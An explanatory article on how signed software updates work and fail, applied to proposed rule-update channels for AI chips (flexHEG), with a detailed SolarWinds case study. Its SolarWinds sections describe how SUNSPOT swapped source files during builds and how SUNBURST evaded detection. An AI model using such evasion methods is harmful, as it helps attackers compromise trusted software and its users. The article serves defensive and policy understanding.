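# Hijacked software updates and the security of rule updates for AI chips

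## How does a signed software update work?

A software update is new code that a vendor sends to devices already in use. Phones, laptops, routers and data-centre processors all take updates, usually over the internet and often with no human involved. The path from vendor to device is called the update channel. A device will run almost anything that arrives through this channel, so vendors put a cryptographic signature on each update, and well-designed devices reject code without a valid signature.

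Attackers have got malicious code through anyway, several times, by taking over the channel of a vendor that customers trusted. CISA's *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists hijacked updates among the common techniques. A hijack is any use of a trusted update channel by someone not entitled to it. (A company or government that misuses a channel it lawfully runs poses a different problem, with different remedies.)

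Hijacked updates matter for AI because some proposals for governing it would put rules on the chips that train and run large models. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes one such design, called flexHEG. A small processor beside each AI chip would check the chip's work against a set of rules, which might include a requirement to count the arithmetic operations in a training run. Because AI and its governance both change fast, the design lets approved parties alter the rules later by sending the chips an update. Anyone who hijacked the update channel could also change what a chip may do or must report. How easily that could happen depends a good deal on how ordinary updates work and where they have failed.

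### From source code to signature

Suppose a company makes network cards for servers. Each card runs firmware, the low-level code that controls a device and stays in its memory when the power goes off. Version 7 of the firmware has a flaw that lets an outsider take over the card, so the company writes version 8 to fix it. To replace version 7 on a card in a data centre, version 8 goes through six stages: source, build, signing, distribution, verification on the device, and activation.

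The source is the text that programmers write. A careful company keeps it in a version control system, which records who changed which line and when, and has colleagues review the changes. A build server then compiles the source into the bytes that the card's processor can run. Customers receive these bytes, but hardly anyone reads them, so both reviewers and customers depend on the build server to compile the source faithfully.

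Signing needs two pieces of mathematics. The first is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, returns 256 bits whether the file is one page or a gigabyte. Changing a single bit of version 8 gives a completely different fingerprint, and if the hash function is secure, nobody has a practical way to find a second file with the same fingerprint. Cryptographers have broken some older hash functions, and a device that still accepts them is vulnerable to forged updates.

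The second is the public-key signature. The company generates two linked numbers, a private signing key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. To sign a firmware file *m*, the company computes the fingerprint *h = H(m)*, where *H* is the hash function, then computes the signature *s = Sign(private key, h)* and sends out *m* and *s* together. A card that receives a file *m′* computes *H(m′)* itself and runs *Verify(public key, H(m′), s)*. The check passes only if the private key produced *s* from that same fingerprint. Knowing the public key gives no practical help in making new signatures.

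*Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST and the National Security Agency, describes the usual procedure for signing firmware. Developers submit the finished build, and one or more approvers examine it. The signing system checks the approvals and then applies the production key, which is probably stored in a hardware security module, a device that uses a key without releasing it. Test versions are signed with a separate development key that products in the field don't accept. The white paper also advises companies to isolate the signing system from other networks as far as they can, to keep logs that an intruder can't overwrite, and to consider requiring two people to approve each release.

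A hardware security module makes the signing key hard to steal. It protects much less against an intruder who can get a file into the signing queue, because the module cannot check what the file does.

The card also needs a way to identify the company's public key. For firmware, the maker typically installs the key in the product. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a NIST draft (Regenscheid, 2017), describes a variant in which the device stores only a hash of the public key. The update then includes the full key, which the device checks against the stored hash before using it.

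Applications for a general operating system usually rely on a code-signing certificate instead, which is a signed statement from a certification authority that a given public key belongs to a given company. The computer stores the public keys of a few such authorities, called trust anchors, and checks each signature in the chain from an anchor down to the program.

Certificates give attackers another target, the certificate authority, which they can deceive or break into, but they also make recovery easier. If a thief steals a company's signing key, the authority can revoke the old certificate and issue one for a new key. Some vendors also have an independent service stamp each signature with the date, so that computers can still accept what the company signed before the theft. A company that installs its key directly in its products has fewer options, and Cooper and colleagues warn that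 such a key is hard to replace. They also advise against permanent trust anchors, because a device that relies on one cannot be made secure again if the matching private key leaks.

### From server to running code

The company now uploads version 8 along with a manifest, a short signed file that describes the update. *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021) is the reference description of this half of the process, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. It concerns small connected devices, but Moran and colleagues say that nothing in it restricts it to them. The architecture doesn't assume any particular delivery route. A card might fetch the files from the company's server or a rented delivery network, or an engineer might bring them on a USB stick. The signatures on the manifest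 and the firmware therefore have to protect the update, whatever route it takes.

This limits what an intruder who controls only the distribution server can do. If the cards check signatures properly, the intruder can't pass off an invented version 8 as genuine, but can still withhold the real one. The Update Framework's *Security*, part of the documentation for an open design for update systems, describes an "indefinite freeze" attack, in which a server keeps offering files the device has already seen, so that its owner never learns of newer ones. Every signature our network card checked would be valid, but it would keep running the flawed version 7.

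Once the manifest arrives, the card has several questions to settle before it installs anything:

- Does the card hold a key for whoever signed this, and may that party make this kind of change?
- Do the bytes match the signature?
- Is the update meant for this model of card?
- Is it newer than the firmware now running?

Only the second is purely a matter of cryptography. The first involves Regenscheid's distinction between authentic and authorised updates. An update is authentic if it came unaltered from its claimed source, normally the manufacturer. It is authorised if the party entitled to approve its installation, normally the device's owner, has done so. A device can enforce both. Moran and colleagues give the example of critical infrastructure equipment that rejects firmware unless both the firmware's author and the equipment's operator have signed it. The same idea extends to k-of-n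 approval, in which any k of n named parties must sign.

If the update passes these checks, the card stores version 8 and restarts. The bootloader, a small program that selects what to run next, runs first. Under secure boot, it checks the firmware's signature again at every start before running it, in case someone has altered or replaced the stored firmware since the download. Activation is complete when version 8 is running.

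Engineers generally avoid updating the bootloader, or at least a minimal part of it, because a failed update could leave the device unable to start. The cryptography in the code they don't update then has to last as long as the hardware. For bootloader code that can never change, Moran and colleagues recommend signature schemes that a quantum computer couldn't break. In 2021 they estimated that, in the worst case, quantum computers might be able to extract today's kinds of signing key by about 2030.

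Version 7 is still a problem because the company's signature on it remains valid. An attacker who kept a copy could get the card to install it and then use the old flaw. Rollback protection prevents this by making the device refuse any version older than one it has already accepted. Petrie and Aarne explain that AI chips with this protection run firmware only if its version number is greater than a value held in secure memory. The version number has to be part of what the company signs, as Cooper and colleagues recommend; otherwise the attacker could relabel version 7 as version 9.

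Rollback protection can interfere with recovery from a faulty update. New firmware sometimes fails to start, so many devices keep the previous version as a backup, but this is the version that rollback protection is supposed to block. Some manufacturers compromise with a special procedure for going back. Regenscheid mentions one that requires a person to be physically present at the machine, which stops remote attackers but would be tedious across a data centre with thousands of cards. Rollback protection also allows what The Update Framework calls a "fast-forward" attack, in which an attacker who can set the version number in the update's metadata sets it very high, so that every later genuine update looks out of date.

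### What a valid signature proves

If the card's check succeeds, and the hash function and signature scheme are sound, then someone who could use the private key signed exactly these bytes. The card can't distinguish between the company, a thief with a copy of the key, and an intruder in the company's signing system.

A properly signed update can still be harmful, as version 7 was because of its serious hole. It can also be out of date, so the device needs a version check and some way to notice that updates have stopped coming. And it may not match the source code that the company's engineers reviewed, or that the company published, because the signature covers the output of the build. If someone altered the program while the build server was compiling it, the company would sign the altered version, and every later check would confirm that it hadn't changed since it was signed.

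NIST's wording on this last point has varied. The white paper concludes that code signing gives assurance against tampering during development, build, distribution and maintenance. Four months later, *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) summarised the paper for a wider audience and claimed this only for distribution and maintenance. The summary is more accurate, because a signature can't reveal tampering that happened before signing.

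Cooper and colleagues list five threats to code signing: theft of the private key, certificates issued to the wrong people, devices that trust keys they shouldn't, malicious code that goes through the signing procedure, and weak cryptography. In all five cases, a malicious update can pass the device's check. Better checking on the device would help with misplaced trust and weak cryptography, but it would do little about a stolen key that hasn't been revoked and nothing about a malicious file that the company signed by its normal procedure.

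The best-known hijacks exploited different stages. Attackers compromised the build stage at CCleaner and, as CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* documents, at SolarWinds. Going by ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017), they compromised distribution and probably source at M.E.Doc. At ASUS, they compromised signing and distribution. In the Flame case, verification failed because Windows accepted a forged certificate.

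### Why attackers want the channel

Moran and colleagues describe an update as "essentially authorized remote code execution". Remote code execution is the ability to run one's own program on somebody else's machine, and it is usually what intruders work hardest to get. An update channel provides this ability by design on every device the vendor serves.

CISA gives two main reasons why customers are so exposed. First, many products need high privileges to work, and others request them by default at installation, which customers often accept without looking further. Antivirus and IT-management tools tend to run on every machine in a network, including the servers that control the others. Second, the products constantly exchange data with their vendor's network. A malicious update therefore arrives through a connection that the customer's firewall already allows, and an intruder whom defenders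 remove can use the same connection to get back in.

Firmware is even more privileged. It runs beneath the operating system, where repair is difficult, and Regenscheid warns that a successful attack could permanently disable a machine or plant persistent malware. The devices he counts as highly privileged include network controllers, like the card in the example, and graphics processing units, which do much of the world's AI training.

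CISA judges that taking over an update channel usually takes strong technical skill and long commitment. It considers the groups most likely to have both the intent and the ability to be advanced persistent threats, the security industry's term for well-resourced teams that often work for a state. Criminals carry out some of the simpler attacks.

Customers can't protect themselves by refusing updates, either. A data centre that blocked the card maker's update channel would be safe from a hijack of that channel, but it would still be running version 7. CISA points out that attackers can also deliberately keep a fix from reaching customers and then exploit the unfixed flaw.

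## How would rules be delivered to AI chips?

The owner of a network card has good reason to install version 8, since it closes a hole that could hurt the owner. But a rule update changes what an AI chip may do or must report, so it may forbid something the owner wants to do, and the owner might refuse to install it or pretend to have installed it. A channel for chip rules therefore has to keep out strangers, as every update channel does, and also make sure an unwilling owner runs the current version.

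The three flexHEG reports, all from April 2025 and with overlapping authors, deal with both problems. One, by Petrie and Aarne, covers the engineering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview and a catalogue of possible rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how states might share control of the rules.

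### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

FlexHEG would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with its memory and the guarantee processor, a small processor that checks the rules. The guarantee processor is simple enough that its whole design could be published for others to check without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour, it sits on the path that carries data and instructions to the AI chip, where it can inspect and block what goes in and out. They think the most promising place for it is the network interface controller, which is more or less the network card of the earlier example.

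In its least restrictive role, the guarantee processor only attests to what the chip has been doing, by signing a statement that the owner can show to a regulator or a rival. It might attest that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, without revealing anything else about the model. The processor can also enforce that limit by blocking any operation that would take a training run past it. Petrie and colleagues expect that most claims the processor can check on the device could become rules in this way.

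Even a simple limit on computation is complicated to enforce, because a large model trains on thousands of chips at once. In Petrie and Aarne's sketch, each guarantee processor keeps a table with an operation count for every chip whose results could have influenced its own data. It sends this table before any data it passes on. The receiving processor adds the new entries and, for chips it already lists, keeps the higher count. The sum of the counts is the amount of computation that could have gone into the result. A single running total would count some work twice whenever chips sent data back and forth. The rule therefore consists of a program that does the counting and a number that sets the limit, and a rule update could replace either.

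The chip needs an enclosure because its owner, among others, might tamper with it to evade the rules. A tamper-evident enclosure may be enough for chips that only attest, since inspectors can look for damage later, but chips that enforce rules need an enclosure that disables them before an intruder gets through. One design runs a fine conductive mesh around the enclosure and monitors the mesh's electrical resistance. A break in the mesh could make capacitors discharge into the chip and burn it out.

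Petrie and colleagues want the self-destruct mechanism to be entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. If engineers manage that, a hijacked rule update could disable chips but couldn't make them self-destruct. Petrie and Aarne think nation states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, at a cost per chip that is hard to estimate. That cost matters because a physical attacker has to open enclosures one by one, while a single update can reach every chip.

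### Who has to sign a rule update?

On an ordinary device, one company's signature is usually enough. FlexHEG would use k-of-n approval instead. The maker installs the public keys of all *n* approvers in the guarantee processor during assembly. The aim is to prevent any single party from imposing restrictions on everybody's chips. Petrie and Aarne publish a short piece of pseudocode for the check, which goes like this:

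1. Compute the SHA-256 fingerprint of the new firmware.
2. Take the signatures one at a time, and skip any from a signer who isn't on the list of approvers.
3. Skip any signer whose valid signature is already in the count.
4. Check the signature against the fingerprint and that signer's public key. If it is valid, count the signer.
5. Accept the update as soon as the count reaches *k*. If the signatures run out first, reject it.

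The third step stops one approver from supplying all *k* signatures. Suppose there are seven approvers and *k* is five. To push a malicious rule, an attacker has to steal five keys or get five organisations to sign it, whereas one would be enough at an ordinary vendor. But any three approvers can block an update by not signing it (with *n* approvers, any *n − k + 1* can). Raising *k* therefore makes updates harder to forge but reduces the number of approvers needed to block one.

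This function checks only signatures. Other code has to check whether the update is newer than the firmware now running, and Petrie and Aarne list secure boot and rollback protection among the features a guarantee processor should have. Extra signatures also give little protection if an intruder controls the build server and five organisations all sign its output without comparing it with the source code.

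Different changes could need different numbers of signatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority to update the whole system and a smaller majority to change a parameter within a set range, which might cover a modest adjustment to a training limit. The range would need to be chosen carefully, because an attacker with too few keys to update the whole system might still have enough to change the parameter.

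An update could also change how the chip accepts later updates, by adding or removing approvers or altering *k*. This avoids a problem that Cooper and colleagues raised about ordinary firmware, where a key built into a product is hard to replace. If a thief steals one approver's key, the others can remove it from the list. But someone who obtained *k* valid signatures just once could install a new list of approvers and lock out the real ones.

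Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states acting as approvers would accept being outvoted. A coalition with enough votes could write a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by one country. The basic configuration in their report therefore requires every approver to sign, with k-of-n voting as the main alternative. They imagine the approvers as a small group of major states or blocs, perhaps with smaller countries sharing one signature.

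Requiring every approver to sign an update makes forgery very difficult, since an attacker needs every key. It also slows genuine updates, including security fixes, and in effect lets the most risk-tolerant approver set the rules. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which one state secretly finds a flaw that frees its chips from the rules and then refuses to sign the update that would fix it. This is one reason they think an agreement based on attestation alone would probably be more stable than one based on enforced rules.

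### Getting owners to install updates

If the chips only attest, the approvers can publish a rule update and let owners install it when they like. Each attestation identifies the set of rules it refers to, so anyone relying on the attestation can check whether those rules are current.

If states rely on attestation to show that everyone is following the same rules, an owner might attest to the newest version and then go back to the old one. Rollback protection prevents that, but Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could then quietly delay its own update until its rivals had updated. For a while, it would be the only one still able to break the new rules.

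An owner who dislikes a rule update can leave it uninstalled. The owner also controls what reaches the device and, as Petrie and colleagues note, could block an order telling the chip to stop. FlexHEG therefore makes the chip stop unless it keeps receiving permission to run.

In Petrie and Aarne's design, the permission is an operating licence, a signed, time-limited message that specifies a minimum firmware version. The guarantee processor tracks time with a secure clock, or counts the chip's working cycles. It blocks the chip if too much time has passed since the last licence, or if the licence requires newer firmware than the version installed.

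Suppose a fleet of chips is running version 12 of the rules and the approvers release version 13 to close a loophole. The next licences require version 13 or later. An owner who wants to stay on version 12 can refuse the new licence and keep using the chips until the old licence expires, but must then update or stop using them.

Licences and updates can reach the chip by any route, so the scheme would also work in a data centre with no internet connection. An owner can put off a new rule for at most the length of a licence, so three-month licences allow a delay of up to three months. Shorter licences reduce the delay but make more work for the operator. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences through data diodes, which are links that carry data in one direction only, so that frequent deliveries wouldn't create a way for secrets to leak out. One weakness of counting cycles instead of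 time is that an owner could leave a chip idle and save the permitted cycles for later.

Aarne and Petrie describe a variant with no separate licence. Each update has a set lifetime, for example three months, and the chip locks down when it expires unless a newer update has arrived. The first versions might last only a month, so that approvers could fix early bugs quickly, and later ones could last longer as the firmware became more stable. If AI started changing faster, the approvers could shorten the lifetimes again.

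A lifetime of this kind applies to every chip running the update, whereas an authority can issue licences chip by chip. The authority could refuse to renew a missing chip's licence, which would be useful against smugglers. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a licence requirement for general use is "effectively a remote off-switch". People disagree about whether such controls would themselves make chips less secure.

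Expiry dates limit the freeze attack, because a flexHEG chip that received no newer version would eventually stop. However, they also let someone shut down chips without forging anything, by preventing new updates or licences from arriving. Cutting off delivery might be difficult, as an owner could carry the files in by hand, but disabling the approvers' signing systems until the current updates or licences expired would work against every chip.

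### When the approvers can't agree

The approvers might also fail to produce an update because they disagree about its contents. If the current version expired in the meantime, all the chips would lock down, and any approver with a veto could use that threat to extract concessions. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current version.

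The right fraction is hard to choose. If one signature is enough, an approver could agree to a stricter update in public while secretly extending the old version for use in its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. Requiring more signatures makes this harder but brings back the threat of a lockdown. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two could refuse to sign an extension until the third gave in to their demands.

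Aarne and Petrie offer two further remedies. Chips could attest to the version they are running, although an owner might claim that some chips were lost in transit and couldn't attest. Or each approver's signing key could be kept inside a guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and never sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details of the second remedy to further research.

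Outside attackers could also exploit extensions. If every approver has to sign an update but a majority can extend one, a thief with a majority of the keys couldn't write new rules. The thief could still keep an old version valid after the approvers had found a flaw in it, at least on chips whose owners cooperated or hadn't yet received the fix.

An expired chip could fall back on a baseline ruleset instead of locking down. This would be a restrictive set of rules that nobody can revoke, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. The ruleset might allow any computation on a cluster too small to be dangerous, or particular models that authorities have signed as safe. Owners could then still use their chips in these ways if the update channel failed.

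However, the approvers couldn't force owners to accept a repair to the baseline ruleset, so any security hole in it might be permanent. Choosing how strict to make the baseline is also hard, because a generous one leaves little to govern and a very strict one is hardly better than a lockdown. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline ruleset would be too technically difficult for early versions of flexHEG, though developers could perhaps add it later.

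Another option is a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. Making every update voluntary would have roughly this effect, since owners would install only the updates that gave them more freedom. Voluntary updates would protect owners from abusive new rules, but again nobody could make them install a security fix.

### What exists in December 2026

FlexHEG is still a proposal. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, but this is far from the full design. In April 2025, they estimated that a dedicated project could deploy flexHEG within two to four years if it proved easy to fit to current hardware. Building it into the AI chips themselves would take longer. They estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work to when the new chips displace the old ones in frontier AI.

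Chips already in use have part of what a rule channel would need, such as signed firmware and some ability to attest to the software they have loaded. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a manufacturer might be able to modify the firmware of existing chips so that they need occasional authorisation to keep running. The ordinary firmware channel would then carry rules, without new hardware.

The products and laws now taking shape mostly concern where chips are. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. American policymakers have become interested in location verification as a way to detect this smuggling.

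On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, announced that it "will require" neocloud providers outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence, but gave no starting date. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. NVIDIA introduced the tool in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes it as software that estimates location from server data and communication delays.

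The time a chip takes to reply to a message limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If a trusted server sends a chip a message and gets a signed reply after a time *t*, the chip can be no farther away than *ct/2*, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,500 kilometres. An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look nearer unless someone has extracted the chip's identity key and put it in a different device. Petrie and colleagues say that the method usually locates a chip only to within a country.

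A location check of this sort isn't a rule update, because it produces information about the chip without changing what the chip is allowed to do. Petrie and colleagues likewise distinguish location verification from location restrictions, which would put a chip into a limited mode if it couldn't show that it was somewhere permitted. NVIDIA presents Fleet Intelligence as a tool for verification, and its announcement doesn't mention restricting or disabling chips. An attacker who hijacked the updates of a tool like this might be able to falsify or suppress location reports. That would be serious for export control, but the chips would have no rules for the attacker to rewrite.

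The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress since May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version in March 2026, which Rehman (2026) quotes at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a critique by a self-described non-lawyer. That version would require the Commerce Department, within a year of enactment, to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips so that officials could reliably verify whether someone had illegally diverted them.

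The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and periodic audits at the customer's site would count. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, written assurances from companies, and location pings as the options. Commerce would choose among them, so the law might not require any new code on the chips. A separate rule, also due within a year, would require companies to report to the Bureau of Industry and Security whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip hadn't been diverted, including when there was evidence of tampering.

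The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the pings are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, later said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could do it, though never in writing.

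The bill was not yet law at the start of December 2026. Its supporters are trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* on a move to add three export-control measures to the defence bill. In November, Newsroom America still listed the Act as one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the package. Rehman expected the defence bill's final text in December.

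None of the provisions that Rehman quotes requires a remote off-switch or rules that someone could change after the sale. The Act would also give Commerce two years from enactment to assess "enhanced" mechanisms beyond the first round, and up to two more to require any it found appropriate, so the stronger measures might not arrive until about 2030. Whether they could include a remote off-switch will depend on the wording that Congress adopts.

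## How did SolarWinds come to sign its attackers' code?

Nobody yet runs an update channel for chip rules, so evidence about how one might fail has to come from ordinary software. The SolarWinds case is especially useful because the signature check worked as intended. SolarWinds itself signed the malicious code, and its investigators later published a detailed account of how that happened.

SolarWinds is a Texas company that sells software for managing computer networks. Its product Orion runs on a server inside the customer's network and monitors the other machines there. Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds released several versions of Orion that contained a backdoor called SUNBURST, a hidden program that lets an intruder control a computer remotely. The attackers had inserted it with another program, SUNSPOT, which they had planted on a SolarWinds build server. The White House's *Fact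 Sheet Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) attributed the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, and US intelligence agencies had high confidence in that attribution.

### The break-in and the trial run

Investigators moved their estimate of when the attack began back as they learned more. In January 2021, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. About four months later, SolarWinds reported evidence that the intruders had been in its systems by about January 2019. The company still didn't know how they had got in, but thought the most likely routes were a previously unknown flaw in another firm's product, guessed passwords, or a trick played on an employee.

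The intruders used stolen credentials, read some employees' email, studied how SolarWinds built its software, and moved files that the company believes held source code for Orion and other products. CrowdStrike, one of the firms SolarWinds hired to investigate, concluded that the intruders understood Orion's build process before they wrote SUNSPOT to interfere with it.

In October 2019, the attackers tested their method by inserting code without the backdoor into a build of Orion, which SolarWinds sent to its customers, according to Krebs on Security (2021). *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, calls this a "dry run". It showed the attackers that their code could pass through the company's build, signing and distribution undetected. They waited about four months before inserting anything harmful.

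### How SUNSPOT changed the build

A timestamp inside SUNSPOT suggests that the attackers compiled it on 20 February 2020. They gave it a file name resembling that of a Windows component and set it to start whenever the build server started. From CrowdStrike's analysis, it worked roughly like this:

1. Once a second, SUNSPOT looked through the running programs for MSBuild, the Microsoft tool that SolarWinds used to compile its software.
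2. When it found MSBuild, it read the tool's instructions from memory to see whether the project was Orion.
3. If so, it computed the fingerprint of one source file, *InventoryManager.cs*, and compared it with a stored value. It also checked the fingerprint of the malicious replacement that it carried.
4. If both matched, it saved a copy of the genuine file and put the replacement in its place before the compiler read it.
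5. When MSBuild had finished, it restored the genuine file and deleted the spare copy.

A failed build would have led an engineer to look for the cause, so the attackers worked hard to prevent one. For example, the fingerprint check in the third step meant that SUNSPOT would leave *InventoryManager.cs* alone if a SolarWinds programmer had edited it in the meantime, since the replacement might no longer fit the rest of the program. The attackers also suppressed any compiler warnings their code might have produced, so that these wouldn't appear in the build logs. And they could tell SUNSPOT to finish any swap in progress before exiting, because killing it halfway through might have left a half-altered project for someone to find.

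Build servers are often poorly equipped to catch this kind of attack. Companies set them up to build software efficiently and often leave out security tools that might slow them down, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers explained in SC Media's *Sunspot malware scoured servers for SolarWinds builds that it could weaponize*.

### Why the source looked clean and the signature was valid

A build server works from a copy of the source code in the company's official repository. SUNSPOT changed only that copy, and only while the compiler was using it, so after the build the backdoor was only in the compiled program. SolarWinds found that the attackers never modified the repository. Anyone who reviewed the code there, or opened the build server's copy an hour after the build, would have read the genuine *InventoryManager.cs*.

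SolarWinds then signed that program by its normal procedure. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the report that made the attack public, dates the signature on one infected file to 24 March 2020. The attackers had altered the program before the company computed its fingerprint, so the signature covered the altered version, and they didn't need to steal the signing key or forge anything. Customers' computers correctly confirmed that the file had come from SolarWinds and hadn't changed since it was signed.

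A hardware security module would have made no difference, and extra approvers would probably not have helped unless one of them had compared the compiled program with the source. Even then, the backdoor was easy to overlook, because the attackers had written it in the style of the surrounding code, with plausible names, and placed it in a part of Orion that already had reason to communicate over the network.

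### How SUNBURST stayed hidden

SUNBURST ran only once its file had reached a randomly chosen age of 12 to 14 days (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020, *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details*). A customer who tested the update on a spare machine for a week would have noticed nothing wrong.

After the delay, the backdoor checked the computer's network. It stopped if the computer didn't belong to an organisation's Windows network, or if that network had one of about a dozen names that seem to belong to SolarWinds' internal networks. Engineers testing Orion at the company were therefore unlikely to see the backdoor operating. If it found certain analysis tools running, it paused and tried again later. It also changed the settings of some security services so that they wouldn't run when the computer next started.

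If these checks passed, SUNBURST contacted the attackers through the domain name system, the directory that computers constantly use to turn internet names into numerical addresses. It looked up long, random-looking names under a domain that the attackers controlled. In its first messages, these names contained the victim's network name in encoded form, which the attackers could decode to learn which organisation had installed the update. They sent back an address that SUNBURST treated as an instruction to keep waiting, become active, or switch off for good.

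The attackers chose which victims to pursue, and most copies of SUNBURST never got beyond the waiting mode. An active copy received the name of another server, which sent it commands to list, write or run files, stop programs, change system settings, or restart the machine. The copy disguised its messages to this server as the reports that genuine Orion software sends to SolarWinds. The server's replies looked like harmless technical data, with the commands scattered through it. Eckels and colleagues believe the attackers gave victims separate servers to help keep their operations apart, so that a defender who found one server wouldn't necessarily find the others.

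After the first, widely spread implant, the attackers sent further malicious code, called a second stage, to selected victims. FireEye found one such program, TEARDROP, which ran only in memory and loaded a commercial tool for controlling hacked machines. But the attackers preferred to use as little malware as possible. Once they had working passwords for a network, they routinely removed their backdoors and logged in as its staff would, usually from internet addresses in the victim's own country, so installing a clean version of Orion would no longer have shut them out.

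In June 2020, the attackers also removed their code from SolarWinds' build environment, and later versions of Orion didn't contain the SUNBURST backdoor. Customers who installed one of these versions removed the backdoor without knowing it had been there, though the attackers might already have had another way in.

### How many organisations did the attack reach?

The most often quoted number, 18,000, comes from SolarWinds' *Form 8-K* (2020), a filing to the US stock-market regulator on 14 December. The company had written to about 33,000 Orion customers and believed that fewer than 18,000 might have installed an infected version.

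SolarWinds later pointed out that journalists had mistaken this figure for the number of organisations the attackers actually hacked. Some customers had downloaded the update without installing it, and others ran Orion on a server with no internet access, where SUNBURST could not receive instructions. The company estimated from a sample of domain-lookup records that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST.

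The government's count was similar to that of SolarWinds, which had an obvious interest in a low figure. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021), the deputy national security adviser Anne Neuberger said that the attackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, compared with roughly 18,000 downloads. The government's total may include some organisations that the attackers reached by other routes, since CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01* mentions evidence of break-ins that didn't involve Orion. On either count, the attackers went on to compromise fewer than one in a hundred of the customers who had downloaded the update.

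The larger number better measures the access the attackers gained by controlling the update channel. The White House said they could spy on, or potentially disrupt, more than 16,000 computer systems. They mostly wanted to spy, and the small number of victims seems to reflect that choice more than any technical obstacle. Neuberger said that any files or emails on a compromised network were probably compromised too. She was also concerned that access on this scale could be used for disruption. Many of the hacked companies were technology firms, whose products the attackers might have been able to use to break into more networks.

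### Missed warnings

Customers had noticed odd behaviour before December 2020. SolarWinds later found two cases in its support records that it thought might be related to SUNBURST. It had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies, but none of them found the cause. The second arrived in November 2020, and SolarWinds again didn't find the backdoor.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds in 2023. It alleged that the company learned in the middle of 2020 that customers, including government agencies, had suffered attacks that might be traceable to Orion, according to a summary of the complaint by the law firm Holland & Knight (2023). *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (Prager and Sarlitto, 2024) reports that a judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024 and allowed only claims about a security statement on the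 company's website to proceed.

Security specialists disagreed about how much the company should have noticed. Oliver Tavakoli of the security firm Vectra told SC Media that support cases for complicated software often end without an explanation, and that it would help to know how many others had ended the same way. Brandon Hoffman of Netenrich thought that if the suspicious activity was related to SUNBURST, investigators should have detected it in both cases. Tavakoli's point seems fair, because two unexplained faults among hundreds of inquiries are a weak pattern. It's more worrying that three companies examined an infected installation together and still missed the backdoor. They were presumably looking for an intruder who had broken into Orion from outside, and had no particular reason to suspect code that SolarWinds had signed.

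In the end, the discovery came from a victim with unusual expertise. FireEye, a company that investigates break-ins for a living, detected an intruder in its own network in November 2020 and traced the intrusion to Orion. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December, and FireEye published its report the next day. By then, infected versions of Orion had been in circulation for almost nine months, and the intruders had been inside SolarWinds for nearly two years. (How this compares with other hijacks is a question for a later section.)

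### The emergency response

CISA issued its emergency directive the same day as FireEye's report. The agency ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected versions of Orion immediately, which it called the only known mitigation, and to report by noon the next day. They also had to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised.

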